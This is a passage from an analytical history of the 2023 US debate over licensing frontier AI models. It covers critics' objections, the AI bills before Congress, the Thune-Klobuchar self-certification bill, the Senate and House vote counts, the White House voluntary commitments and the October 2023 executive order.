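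### Would the companies have accepted a bill?

By mid-November, Microsoft and IBM had both responded favorably to specific proposals, contrary to Paul Barrett's July prediction that companies would find fault with any specific bill. Microsoft had praised the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, asking mainly for more attention to AI's opportunities, such as better public services. IBM had endorsed a bill, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in mid-November with Amy Klobuchar and four other senators. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, called it "thoughtful and practical" in a collection of endorsements published by Thune's office.

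Neither case is strong evidence about companies' support for licensing. The framework left out the details that a company would be most likely to fight over. IBM did endorse a specific text, but it was not a licensing bill, so IBM did not have to give up anything it had argued for.

The European Union's AI Act was a harder test of the companies' support, because the EU was already negotiating its wording. *Questions for labs*, citing reports by TIME and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, concluded that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied against rules for foundation models, and that this was inconsistent with OpenAI's public statements. This is one commentator's judgement about a different law, and a company can support licences for a few frontier models and still think the European rules were badly written. But the reported lobbying suggests that Barrett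 was right to distrust general endorsements.

A US licensing bill would soon have forced OpenAI to be more specific about which models should need a licence. Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would need one. Less than three weeks later, Altman was talking about models 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4. If the senators had written their example into a bill, OpenAI would have had to either accept a licensing requirement for a product it was already selling or oppose the law its chief executive had asked for.

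## Which objections to licensing had gained ground before November?

Organised opposition to licensing began on the day Sam Altman proposed it to the Senate, six months before OpenAI's board fired him. By the end of July 2023, critics had published all four of their main objections. The two that had spread furthest by November were that licences would protect the biggest AI companies and that open models could not comply. But there is no public sign that these arguments led any supporter of licensing in Congress to abandon it.

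### The first critics

On 16 May Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, called the idea of a national AI regulator that issues licences "seriously flawed". The same week, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* around the end of May.

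These organisations tend to oppose new regulators. An R Street writer had already criticised proposals for a digital agency that were fashionable in 2019 and 2020. The organisations' reaction to Altman is therefore weak evidence of whether opinion was shifting.

The summer's critics are more informative because they worked on AI themselves and wanted some regulation of it. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on 10 June. Jeremy Howard (2023), who co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* on 10 July.

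Howard was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), which contains the best replies to the critics. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They worried that future models could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They wanted safety standards, reporting duties and some way to enforce the standards.

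"Frontier AI Regulation" listed licensing as one of three options for enforcement, alongside voluntary certification and a regulator that punishes violations after the fact. It said licences were "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and might be excessive for the models of 2023. Howard's essay makes the paper's support for licensing sound firmer than it was.

### Licences would protect incumbents

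Large companies can pay for a licence more easily than small ones. Americans for Prosperity pointed out that OpenAI already had billions of dollars in backing, so Altman could afford the rules he was asking for. A promising start-up might deliberately stay too small to need a licence, or sell itself to a bigger company, as Jennifer Huddleston warned in Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023), ten days after Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework. She found it ironic that critics of concentration in the technology industry were sponsoring the idea.

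Kapoor and Narayanan thought concentration would also make AI less safe. If thousands of applications use the same model, they all share its security flaws. If many employers use the same model to screen applicants, it could reject the same person at all of them.

Howard was more concerned about power than markets. On his view, licensing would be most dangerous if AI became as powerful as safety advocates expected. People inside a few licensed companies would then have full access to it, while everyone else would get a restricted chatbot. The companies could use their best models to build better ones, which would widen the gap. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, and anyone who wanted that power would try to capture the board.

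Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of this objection. They wrote that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough experts, and that governments should work to prevent this. They suggested subsidizing smaller developers, involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and requiring officials to wait before working for companies they had regulated.

A narrow licence would also affect few small firms. Howard thought GPT-4 might have cost about $100 million to train, and a company that can spend that much can probably afford an application. In May, Altman presented the small number of developers as an advantage because the new agency could concentrate on them, according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. But training gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller developers,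 and nobody had shown that subsidies would offset the burden on them.

The gap in power that worried Howard is harder to blame on licensing alone, because OpenAI already let the public use GPT-4 only through its own service without any law requiring it. Licensing would widen the gap only if it stopped rivals from catching up or publishing their own models.

### Open models could not comply

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or control who uses it. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported that some people expected licensing to harm open models first, because a licence holder would probably need a single point of control. Adam Thierer of R Street called Meta's LLaMA model the "canary in the coal mine".

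Howard thought no amount of paperwork could guarantee a general-purpose model's safety. He compared such a model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner will never misuse it. A company can limit misuse by controlling access to its model, but if someone published an identical model, users could retrain it for any purpose. In his view, requiring developers to guarantee a model's safety therefore amounts to banning open frontier models.

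He wanted to regulate the use of AI instead, arguing that a model only calculates numbers and can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. He thought the law should deal with risky applications and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also suggested protecting dangerous equipment itself, such as machines that print DNA.

Anderljung and colleagues gave two main reasons to intervene before a model's release. Someone could steal or leak the model before then, and developers often use models internally first. They noted that US law already requires special certification to test experimental aircraft and requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government. They were willing to accept limits on open models, and thought it might be prudent not to publish potentially dangerous models until someone had found a safe way to deploy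 them.

Both sides expected strict rules to keep some powerful models closed, but disagreed about whether this would make people safer. Howard thought most people would use open models to create and protect, so wide access would help defenders more than criminals. Anderljung and colleagues were more worried that a dangerous model would spread before anyone could stop it. Neither side could prove its case with the models of mid-2023. Anderljung and colleagues did not think existing models posed severe risks yet, and Howard acknowledged that the best open ones were not as good as GPT-4.

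Kapoor and Narayanan added that malicious developers would ignore the law. They noted that training an image classifier to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, would cost less than $1 million to train. They argued that governments would need increasing surveillance of computing to enforce a licence, which would delay such developers by a few years at most. Thierer called the necessary surveillance "Orwellian" in TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*.

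Supporters of licensing could reply that gaining a few years would be worthwhile if researchers used them to develop defences. The enforcement argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument about incumbents, because a licensing rule that everyone ignores can't protect OpenAI from competition. Both arguments could be partly right if licensing stopped start-ups and universities but not criminals or foreign governments, though the enforcement argument would weaken as licensing stopped more developers.

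Wheeler's February 2024 essay for Brookings, *Licensing AI is not the answer*, combines the same two objections. He compared unlicensed open models to pirate radio, recalling a station the FCC had shut down in a Brooklyn attic that ran on a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He did not mention Altman's firing, and his case did not depend on it.

### One regulator could not know every field

Omaar compared a single AI regulator to one agency for all human decision-making. Harm in consumer lending is very different from harm in health care, so the government has different regulators for them. She also noted that the United States had never created a federal internet agency or required every internet company to get a licence from one.

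The R Street Institute asked what special expertise would justify a new agency. It accepted that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argued that deciding how to regulate AI in policing or music takes knowledge of those fields, and that dozens of agencies already have this kind of knowledge. It thought an agency in charge of every use of AI would become "a shadow legislator".

That argument is good against an agency for all AI but much weaker against one that licenses a handful of frontier models. The narrower agency would mostly need technical knowledge, and R Street conceded that there might be some advantage in collecting that in one place. It would judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, for example, and leave mortgage decisions to the banking regulators. Anderljung and colleagues took no position on whether a new or existing agency should do this. They thought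 sector-specific rules would be useful but would probably miss some of the most severe risks.

Blumenthal and Hawley made their framework easier to criticize by adding high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An agency that licensed those uses as well as frontier models would overlap much more with existing regulators. Stanford HAI's November 2023 policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned that an AI "super-regulator" could create conflicting jurisdictions. It preferred incident reporting and outside audits with government oversight, which would let officials learn about models without drastically expanding the government's capacity.

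### Nobody could say which models were dangerous

A licensing law needs a test for which models it covers. Microsoft wanted to start with computing power, but experts told Axios that more computing power does not necessarily mean more risk. The Stanford HAI brief warned that a threshold based on abilities could also be a problem, because in some cases it might not be technically feasible to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a workable rule.

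People who were open to licences shared this concern. In June, the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown centre, told a House committee that a new body might be needed "to license AI software". But in October the centre was still asking for the definitions such a body would need.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested sorting models into four categories by their assessed risk after testing. A regulator might have used these categories to decide what to allow.

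| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer school-level biology questions, though not all the harder ones | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that understands scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release it with careful monitoring and limits on who can get the weights |
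| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also help someone design a pathogen to evade them | Release it with strong safeguards, perhaps only for beneficial uses |
| Severe risks | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it secure, do not release it, and consider deleting it |

A regulator would have found the first and last rows easy but the middle two harder, because telling those two apart takes reliable tests. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the existing tests were at an early stage and that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a regulation. In the meantime, they thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous, and perhaps identify those models by the computing power used to train them.

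Supporters of licensing had therefore largely conceded this objection by July. It showed only that the government might need better tests first, not that licensing was a bad idea.

### Louder opposition in October and November

Suspicion of AI safety advocates also became public in October. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) cites a POLITICO report that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One worked for Blumenthal and had come straight from OpenAI. Many of POLITICO's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. This was about a month before the firing, so the board crisis cannot have started the suspicion.

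Marc Andreessen's manifesto, published in the same month, was a general call for faster technology. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, attacked licensing directly. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported on 31 October that he had called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in an interview. He accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open models.

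Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about that threat. His example shows that a prominent person could fear extinction without serving a company's interests, but the companies may still have acted as Ng claimed. Their disagreement about licensing is a better reason to doubt his account. Google also faced competition from open models, yet it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Elon Musk responded to Ng's point about small developers by saying that the danger came from giant computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

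Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, which began on 1 November. It said that openness makes AI safer and warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power. It eventually had 1,821 signatories, including Ng, Narayanan, Yann LeCun of Meta, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who wanted stronger regulation of technology companies.

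The statement did not mention licensing, and its signatories said they disagreed about how developers should release open models, so it would be wrong to count them all as opponents of licences. But the concern about open models had clearly spread well beyond the free-market groups that attacked Altman's proposal in May.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October gave the critics a new target, although it did not require licences. *What the executive order means for openness in AI* noted this and described the order as good news for openness on balance. But R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* warned that agencies could turn voluntary guidance into a "back-door regulatory regime". Reason reported in November that many observers feared the order could grow into a licensing scheme.

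Investors concentrated on open models. McNamara (2023) reports in *Open Source AI* that by 3 November Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, and others had written to Biden about possible restrictions on such models. *Thankful holidays*, a newsletter from the venture firm Lux Capital, quotes "Reckless Regulators", a column published two weeks earlier, probably in the first half of November, that urged governments to move much more slowly.

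Ng took his case to business and government leaders in San Francisco during the week of the APEC summit, where Altman also spoke. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he urged governments not to pass rules that would stifle open-source development. In his letter in *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI, Actors Reach Accord on AI*, he made much the same distinction as Howard, supporting good rules for applications of AI but not for the underlying technology. On the morning of 17 November, hours before the board announced Altman's firing, Bloomberg Government's *Overregulating AI Will Disrupt Markets and Discourage Competition* (2023) criticised a "growing flurry" of heavy-handed proposals.

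### Whether any legislator changed position

Senators knew about the danger to competition before most of these critics wrote about it. At the May hearing, Blumenthal raised the possibility that a few big companies would control AI, and Hawley was worried about regulatory capture.

Despite these worries, both senators moved towards licensing between May and September, while the think tanks and researchers were publishing their objections. Rubio and Cruz, who spoke against strict federal rules in September, had never supported licences.

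Ng later wrote in *OpenAI Licenses News Archives, Generative Coding From Plan to Pull Request* that the open-source community had made progress in "fending off regulations". He was a campaigner assessing his own side's success, and his remark does not show that any senator changed position. The critics' arguments may have slowed the drafting of a licensing bill in private, but neither Blumenthal nor Hawley is known to have said so.

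Some of the direct lobbying also came later. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) described new efforts to reach lawmakers in early 2024, when Cohere hired its first head of government relations. Many of the 2023 objections were essays, interviews and open letters that senators could easily ignore.

The R Street Institute had predicted in May that a new AI agency would become contentious once Congress started negotiating the details, and that legislators would more likely turn to transparency rules. By 17 November, Blumenthal and Hawley still had not published a bill, so Congress had no text to negotiate.

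## Was a licensing law on its way by November 2023?

No licensing law for frontier AI was close to passing when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI, but none required a licence for a frontier model. Only two Republican senators had publicly supported licences, and in September the speaker of the House had opposed a new AI agency. President Biden's executive order of 30 October made some developers report to the government, but he had no clear legal power to make them wait for its permission.

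### What members had introduced

The most useful count comes from *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023), a list of proposals that might affect generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University who had told WIRED about her doubts over licensing, updated the list on 24 October. If a House bill and its Senate version count as one, it contains 42 bills and three outlines or policy papers. The table groups these 45 items under Lenhart's headings, slightly reworded.

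| Subject | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New agencies and licences | 4 | A licence for dominant digital platforms |
| Commissions, councils and reports | 6 | A commission on how to regulate AI |
| Risk assessment and transparency | 12 | Labels on AI-generated images |
| Data protection | 3 | Stronger privacy rights for children |
| Product design and outright bans | 10 | A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons |
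| AI for the public benefit | 6 | Shared computing for researchers |
| Competition | 1 | Limits on how large platforms treat rivals |
| The government's own AI | 3 | A senior official for new technology in each agency |

Only the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have licensed frontier models, and it was an outline, not a bill.

The total of 42 bills overstates how much Congress was doing about AI. Fifteen were reintroduced proposals, and Lenhart found that most of these had no major changes related to generative AI. One of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, probably no longer covered chatbots after amendments in July. Covington counted more than 30 AI-focused bills on 20 October and nearly three dozen hearings since January.

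Lenhart also left out some subjects, including copyright, computer chips and the workforce, and she warned that she had probably missed some proposals. But she had a heading for licences and was looking for proposals to put under it, so she is unlikely to have missed a bill to license models like GPT-4.

Some members of Congress had taken up the extreme dangers that witnesses described to Blumenthal's subcommittee, but they mostly asked for studies. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the health department to assess whether AI could help someone develop a pathogen or a chemical weapon. The annual intelligence bill included a request for a presidential strategy to help companies and researchers warn the government about such risks. Lenhart thought Congress was approaching long-term threats partly through reports and task forces, which seemed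 reasonable to her at that stage.

As she describes them, none of the 42 bills would have required developers of frontier models even to report their safety tests. By late October, therefore, Congress had no bill that would license these models or set a softer rule for them instead.

The Healthy Technology Act, from the Arizona Republican David Schweikert, was the proposal that came closest to requiring approval for an AI system, but it was meant to expand what AI could do. It would have let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. This was a pure form of the existing-agency approach, in which an established regulator judges a single use of AI.

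The AI bills that had advanced were also modest. Covington reported that those that had passed a committee were largely about the government's own use of AI. For example, a House committee voted 39 to 2 to expand AI training for federal staff. In July, the full Senate voted 91 to 6 to make companies notify the Treasury of certain foreign investments in AI, chips and other sensitive technology. Senators were willing to impose a reporting duty on companies when they were worried about competition with China, but that is weak evidence that they would have made an American developer get permission to release a chatbot.

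### Which proposals created an agency or a licence

The table compares the four items under Lenhart's first heading with the two main alternatives, a study commission and self-certification.

| Proposal | New body | Who would need permission | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Independent oversight body | Developers of models like GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses | Covered |
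| Warren-Graham bill | Commission for digital platforms | Companies that run dominant platforms | No licence for the model itself |
| Digital Platform Commission Act | Commission for digital platforms | Nobody | Coverage unclear |
| Online Privacy Act | Data privacy agency | Nobody | No special rules |
| National AI Commission Act | Temporary advisory commission | Nobody | A subject for study |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Advisory committee only | Nobody | Covered only in certain uses |

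Only one of the 42 bills included a licensing system for technology companies. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced it on 27 July as the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. It would have created an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. A summary from Graham's office gave Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples of the companies the bill was aimed at. Each year, executives of licensed companies would have had to certify that their companies were following the bill's rules on competition, data protection, transparency and national security, or risk losing the licence.

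This licence was for running a platform, not for building a model. Google would have needed one regardless of which models it built. A start-up that did not run a dominant platform could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 without one. None of the conditions Lenhart describes required a model to pass a safety test.

Some coverage blurred the distinction between licensing dominant tech platforms and licensing frontier AI. Lenhart's article about the bill ran in Tech Policy Press under the headline *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things*, and Communications Daily later called the bill the first to envision AI licensing. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* more precisely called it the first proposed legislation with a licensing approach for dominant technology firms. The broader description had some basis, since the biggest platforms were also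 building AI. But anyone who counted the bill as a frontier AI licence would wrongly conclude that Congress had frontier licensing legislation to vote on.

The figure of five Senate supporters of licensing also seems high, since it includes Warren mainly because of this bill. Graham had separately asked for AI licences in May. Only four senators had called for licences for AI itself.

The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day Warren introduced it, and ProPublica's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action. It stalled even though Graham, one of its sponsors, was the senior Republican on that committee.

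Peter Welch's bill was even further from what he had said he wanted. Welch endorsed AI licences at Altman's hearing, and two days later he and Michael Bennet proposed the Digital Platform Commission Act. AGORA's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) describes a commission that would regulate digital platforms, including their AI processes, and a council that would develop platform policies, some of which could be enforceable. Neither AGORA's summary of the bill nor Lenhart's mentions a licence.

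It may not have covered ChatGPT either. The senators had defined a platform as an intermediary between users, or between users and the providers of goods and services. They added a phrase about "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", which could be read to include a chatbot's answers. But Lenhart thought the definition was still aimed at services that connect people, and might not cover one in which a person talks to a chatbot.

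The Online Privacy Act was older still, and its sponsors had made no major changes for generative AI. It belongs under the heading because it would have created an agency, but that agency would have dealt with personal data.

### A commission to study the question

In June, House Democrats Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo and Colorado Republican Ken Buck introduced the National AI Commission Act with five other members from both parties. They wanted 20 experts, half chosen by each party, to review how the government was regulating AI and recommend what it should do next. Covington treated the bill as the House's main alternative to the two Senate frameworks, one from Schumer and the other from Blumenthal and Hawley.

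The commission would have had to consider the central question about licensing, whether the government needed a new body for the most powerful models. According to Lenhart, its tasks under the bill included examining "the feasibility of an oversight structure" for powerful general-purpose systems. It was also supposed to sort uses of AI by risk, as unacceptable, high or limited, or minimal.

It is therefore hard to say whether supporters of the commission were for or against licensing. They could have backed the bill to build a case for a licensing agency, or to gain time because they wanted to avoid one. The R Street Institute, which opposed licensing, liked the bill. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) urged Congress to study licensing schemes and adopt them only as a last resort.

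The commission would have delayed a licensing law in either case. Its first report was due six months after all its members were appointed, its final report six months after that, and a follow-up a year later. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Lieu introduced it, the final recommendations would not have been due until the summer of 2024, during a presidential election campaign. Congress was moving much more slowly than that. Brian Schatz had joined the announcement of the House bill, but by 20 October nobody had introduced a Senate version.

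### Self-certification

Senator John Thune's bill was a more direct competitor to licensing. Thune, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, had been working on self-certification since at least 18 July, when Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023) described a draft under which companies would test and certify their own AI systems. The article added that lawmakers trying to decide which kinds of AI needed strict safety standards had already met scepticism about licensing.

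Axios had reported only eight days earlier that licensing was gaining steam, so the rival proposal did not come from a later retreat from licensing.

Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the finished bill, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, on 15 November, two days before Altman's firing. Their co-sponsors were the Republicans Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito and the Democrats John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján. All six sat on the Commerce Committee, which would consider the bill. They argued that self-certification would cause fewer government bottlenecks than licensing and leave more room for innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI*.

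The full text, in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023), divides the riskier AI systems into two groups by use. "High-impact" systems are built to make decisions about access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance. "Critical-impact" systems affect criminal justice, the operation of critical infrastructure, or the collection of biometric data, such as face scans, without consent. In both groups, the use must also pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

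A company deploying a high-impact system would send the Commerce Department a report on the system's design and safety plans before deployment and every year afterwards. A critical-impact system would need a fuller risk assessment at least 30 days before the public could use it. The company would have 90 days after finishing the assessment to report on it. If it finished on the last permitted day and used all 90 days, the government would receive the report two months after the release.

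The senators also ensured that this review could not become a licence. The commerce secretary could ask for more information but "may not prohibit" a company from releasing a critical-impact system because of what the report contained. Under a three-year plan, the department could set testing standards with help from an outside committee of up to 15 people. The Hill reported that companies would then certify their own compliance with the standards.

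Under the bill, the commerce secretary could fine companies that broke the rules, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation, according to *Congress Ramps Up Its Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the law firm Wiley. So the government could act against a company that skipped its assessment, but it could not block a system just because a properly completed assessment was alarming.

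In practice, one section only requires internet platforms that use generative AI to tell their users about it. The section looks much stricter because its opening clause makes it unlawful to run such a platform, which taken alone would have banned ChatGPT. The next clause permits any platform that notifies its users.

The bill would not have covered GPT-4 just because it was powerful. A company that used GPT-4 to help run a power station might have had to assess the risks, and OpenAI, if it was only the supplier, would have had to tell that company about the training data and the model's known limits. But OpenAI could have released a more capable successor to the public without an assessment, as long as nobody had deployed or intended it for one of the listed uses.

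The definition of "significant risk" also made the bill harder to use against extreme dangers. It required a combination of "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration" harm. Read literally, this excluded the disasters that worried many supporters of licensing frontier models, which might be unlikely but would be terrible if they happened.

One clause mentions a "critical-impact foundation model", a term the bill doesn't define. It may be left over from an earlier draft that dealt with general-purpose models, or it may be a drafting mistake.

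The bill was far from licensing. The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organisation, later recommended two changes that would have brought it close to licensing frontier models: adding advanced general-purpose AI to the critical-impact group, and letting the secretary block a system whose reported risks were unacceptable.

This bill shows that senators who preferred a lighter approach had organised before the board crisis and had made more progress than Blumenthal and Hawley. They had a text and six sponsors, three from each party. The bill does not show that anyone had stopped supporting licences, because none of its sponsors had called for them before, and Klobuchar had not taken a position at any of the three Judiciary hearings. The Commerce Committee did not approve an amended version until 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and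 Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). A bill with a new agency and a power to block releases would probably have taken longer.

### The House

Even if licensing had passed the Senate, it would have had little chance in the House. Grisales reported for NPR in the week of Schumer's first forum that Kevin McCarthy, the Republican speaker, opposed a new agency to oversee AI (*Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress*). The speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on, so McCarthy could probably have kept a licensing bill from reaching a vote.

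McCarthy was interested in AI. In April he arranged for two experts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to brief members, and he stressed that the approach should be bipartisan, according to Fox News. Schumer found him enthusiastic about the Insight Forums when they spoke in July. But the benefits McCarthy talked about were a more efficient government and lower costs. There is no sign that he ever favoured licensing, so his opposition in September was not a loss of support.

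On 3 October the House voted McCarthy out as speaker, and it did not elect a successor until 25 October. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the AI Caucus, said on 16 October that the fight had caused everything to "slow down to stop", including work on AI, according to MeriTalk. The vacancy hurt existing bills like Lieu's, but it cannot have delayed a House bill to license frontier models, because nobody had introduced one.

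Even if the new speaker, Mike Johnson, had been friendlier to licensing, a bill would have faced another obstacle in Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Her committee would have had a strong claim to a bill on AI companies. On 14 November she criticised Biden's executive order for not following a "light touch and market-driven approach", according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce Chair Critiques Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023). If she found that order too heavy, she would have found a licensing agency much harder to accept.

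Her committee was also more interested in a national privacy law. It held three hearings on AI between 18 October and 14 November, on data, energy and communications, and members brought up the need for a privacy law at each of them. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, joined McMorris Rodgers in stressing it at the first. The parties in this committee agreed on personal data, not on AI as senators had hoped their own parties would.

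Jay Obernolte's position before the firing is less clear. He had co-sponsored the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to expensive computing power, and a bill to help the Defense Department buy AI-enabled security products. These bills show that he was interested in AI, but not whether he would have accepted a new regulator. He called licences "the wrong path" in April 2024, after the firing.

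House Republican leaders were still wary of a new regulator after McCarthy lost the speakership. In June 2024 the majority leader, Steve Scalise, told Fox News that there should not be "some new regulatory structure" for AI.

### The votes in the Senate

Even if all 51 Democrats and allied independents supported it, a licensing bill needed nine Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Hawley and Graham would have been two of the nine. The other seven would have been hard to find, because several of the Republicans with the most influence over AI policy had already opposed strict rules or backed something else.

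Ted Cruz of Texas was the firmest opponent. He objected to a "heavy-handed" regime, and in his statement for the Commerce hearing on 12 September (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*), he listed "licensing regimes" and a new agency among proposals he called "extremely onerous". He thought Congress understood so little about AI that it would do more harm than good, and proposed that it "pause before we regulate". He wanted the government to enforce laws that already applied to AI, such as those on credit reports and civil rights.

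In an interview with Bloomberg, Cruz again objected to requiring prior approval for AI innovations, according to Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023). He accepted that the technology had risks but did not think Congress knew enough to judge them. Welch had argued in May that this lack of knowledge was a reason to let an expert agency judge them, but Cruz had ruled that out too.

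As the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz could have obstructed any licensing bill that came before it. Blumenthal and Hawley might have tried to keep their bill in the Judiciary Committee, but Cruz thought his committee should be "at the forefront" of the debate. He and Marco Rubio were both on record against strict rules two months before Sam Altman was fired.

Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, the senior Republican on the Senate's health and education committee, was less direct. In a policy paper that autumn he wrote that a "sweeping, one-size-fits-all approach" to regulating AI would stifle innovation. He preferred to start from particular uses in medicine, education and work, and to rely on traditional laws. He didn't mention licences in the passage that Lenhart quotes, and his view of hospital software, for example, is compatible with wanting a licence for a handful of frontier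 models. But his committee's Republican staff had argued in detail for leaving AI regulation to existing agencies, so he was unlikely to come to support licensing.

Todd Young of Indiana, one of Schumer's three co-hosts, was almost as discouraging. His job was to find out what could pass, and he told POLITICO in a podcast interview that he did not expect sweeping AI legislation, according to Akin's *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023). He expected the Senate to give agencies the staff and money to enforce existing laws, many of which "merely need to be applied" to new circumstances.

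Akin published its summary on 3 August, about six weeks before the first Insight Forum and more than three months before the firing. Young was making a prediction, and he may have liked some ideas that he thought couldn't pass. But he made it publicly before any of the forums took place, so it is harder to blame the forums or the board crisis for low expectations.

Democrats were not certain to vote together either. Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, told POLITICO that "if we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs". The R Street Institute quoted him in its case against licensing, but he was talking about ambitious AI legislation in general, and he may have wanted strict rules and feared getting none. Mazie Hirono, who would also have been one of the 51, had more specific doubts about how to license such a broad technology.

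Judging by the positions senators had taken by November, Blumenthal did not have the support to reach 60 votes, and he still had no bill text to negotiate over. But no public list shows how the other senators would have voted, and a sponsor can win votes by offering changes. Hawley had moved from favouring lawsuits to favouring licences in less than two months. A shock, such as a serious attack using an AI model, could also have changed the politics quickly.

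On 20 October, Covington wrote that no consensus had emerged in Congress on the content of a comprehensive AI law or the process for writing one, though it expected at least some narrow bills to become law. The R Street Institute pointed out that Congress had not even agreed on a definition of AI. It also noted that driverless-car legislation was stuck despite support from both parties, so a licensing law would have needed more than bipartisan support to pass.

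### The voluntary commitments

While Congress debated, the White House asked companies to promise some of what a licensing law might have required. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these promises on 21 July. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, bringing the total to 15.

The companies promised to test new models for dangers such as helping with biological weapons, and to let outside experts take part. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. For the first seven companies, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. The licence that OpenAI had proposed to the Commerce Department in June had a similar limit.

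The commitments gave no one outside the company the power to block a release. A developer could run its tests, decide that the results were good enough and release the model. The Federal Trade Commission might have treated a broken public promise as deception, but it could have acted only after the promise was broken, and it would have had to prove that the promise was specific enough to break.

Companies with opposite views on licensing signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, including Microsoft in July and IBM in September, so signing is not evidence that a company would have accepted a licence or was trying to avoid one.

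The first seven companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, so on paper the commitments were a temporary measure ahead of a law. It is hard to tell whether they also reduced some of the pressure for one, but they had not satisfied Blumenthal.

### What the executive order did

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Most of it instructed federal agencies on matters such as hiring, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The part closest to licensing required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models.

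The order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, the same figure Anthropic had suggested for registration in June. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A company training a model above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and its red-teaming results. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report that too. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below the main threshold, so the reporting requirement was aimed at the next generation of models.

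This was registration and reporting, not licensing, so even alarming test results did not oblige a company to delay a release.

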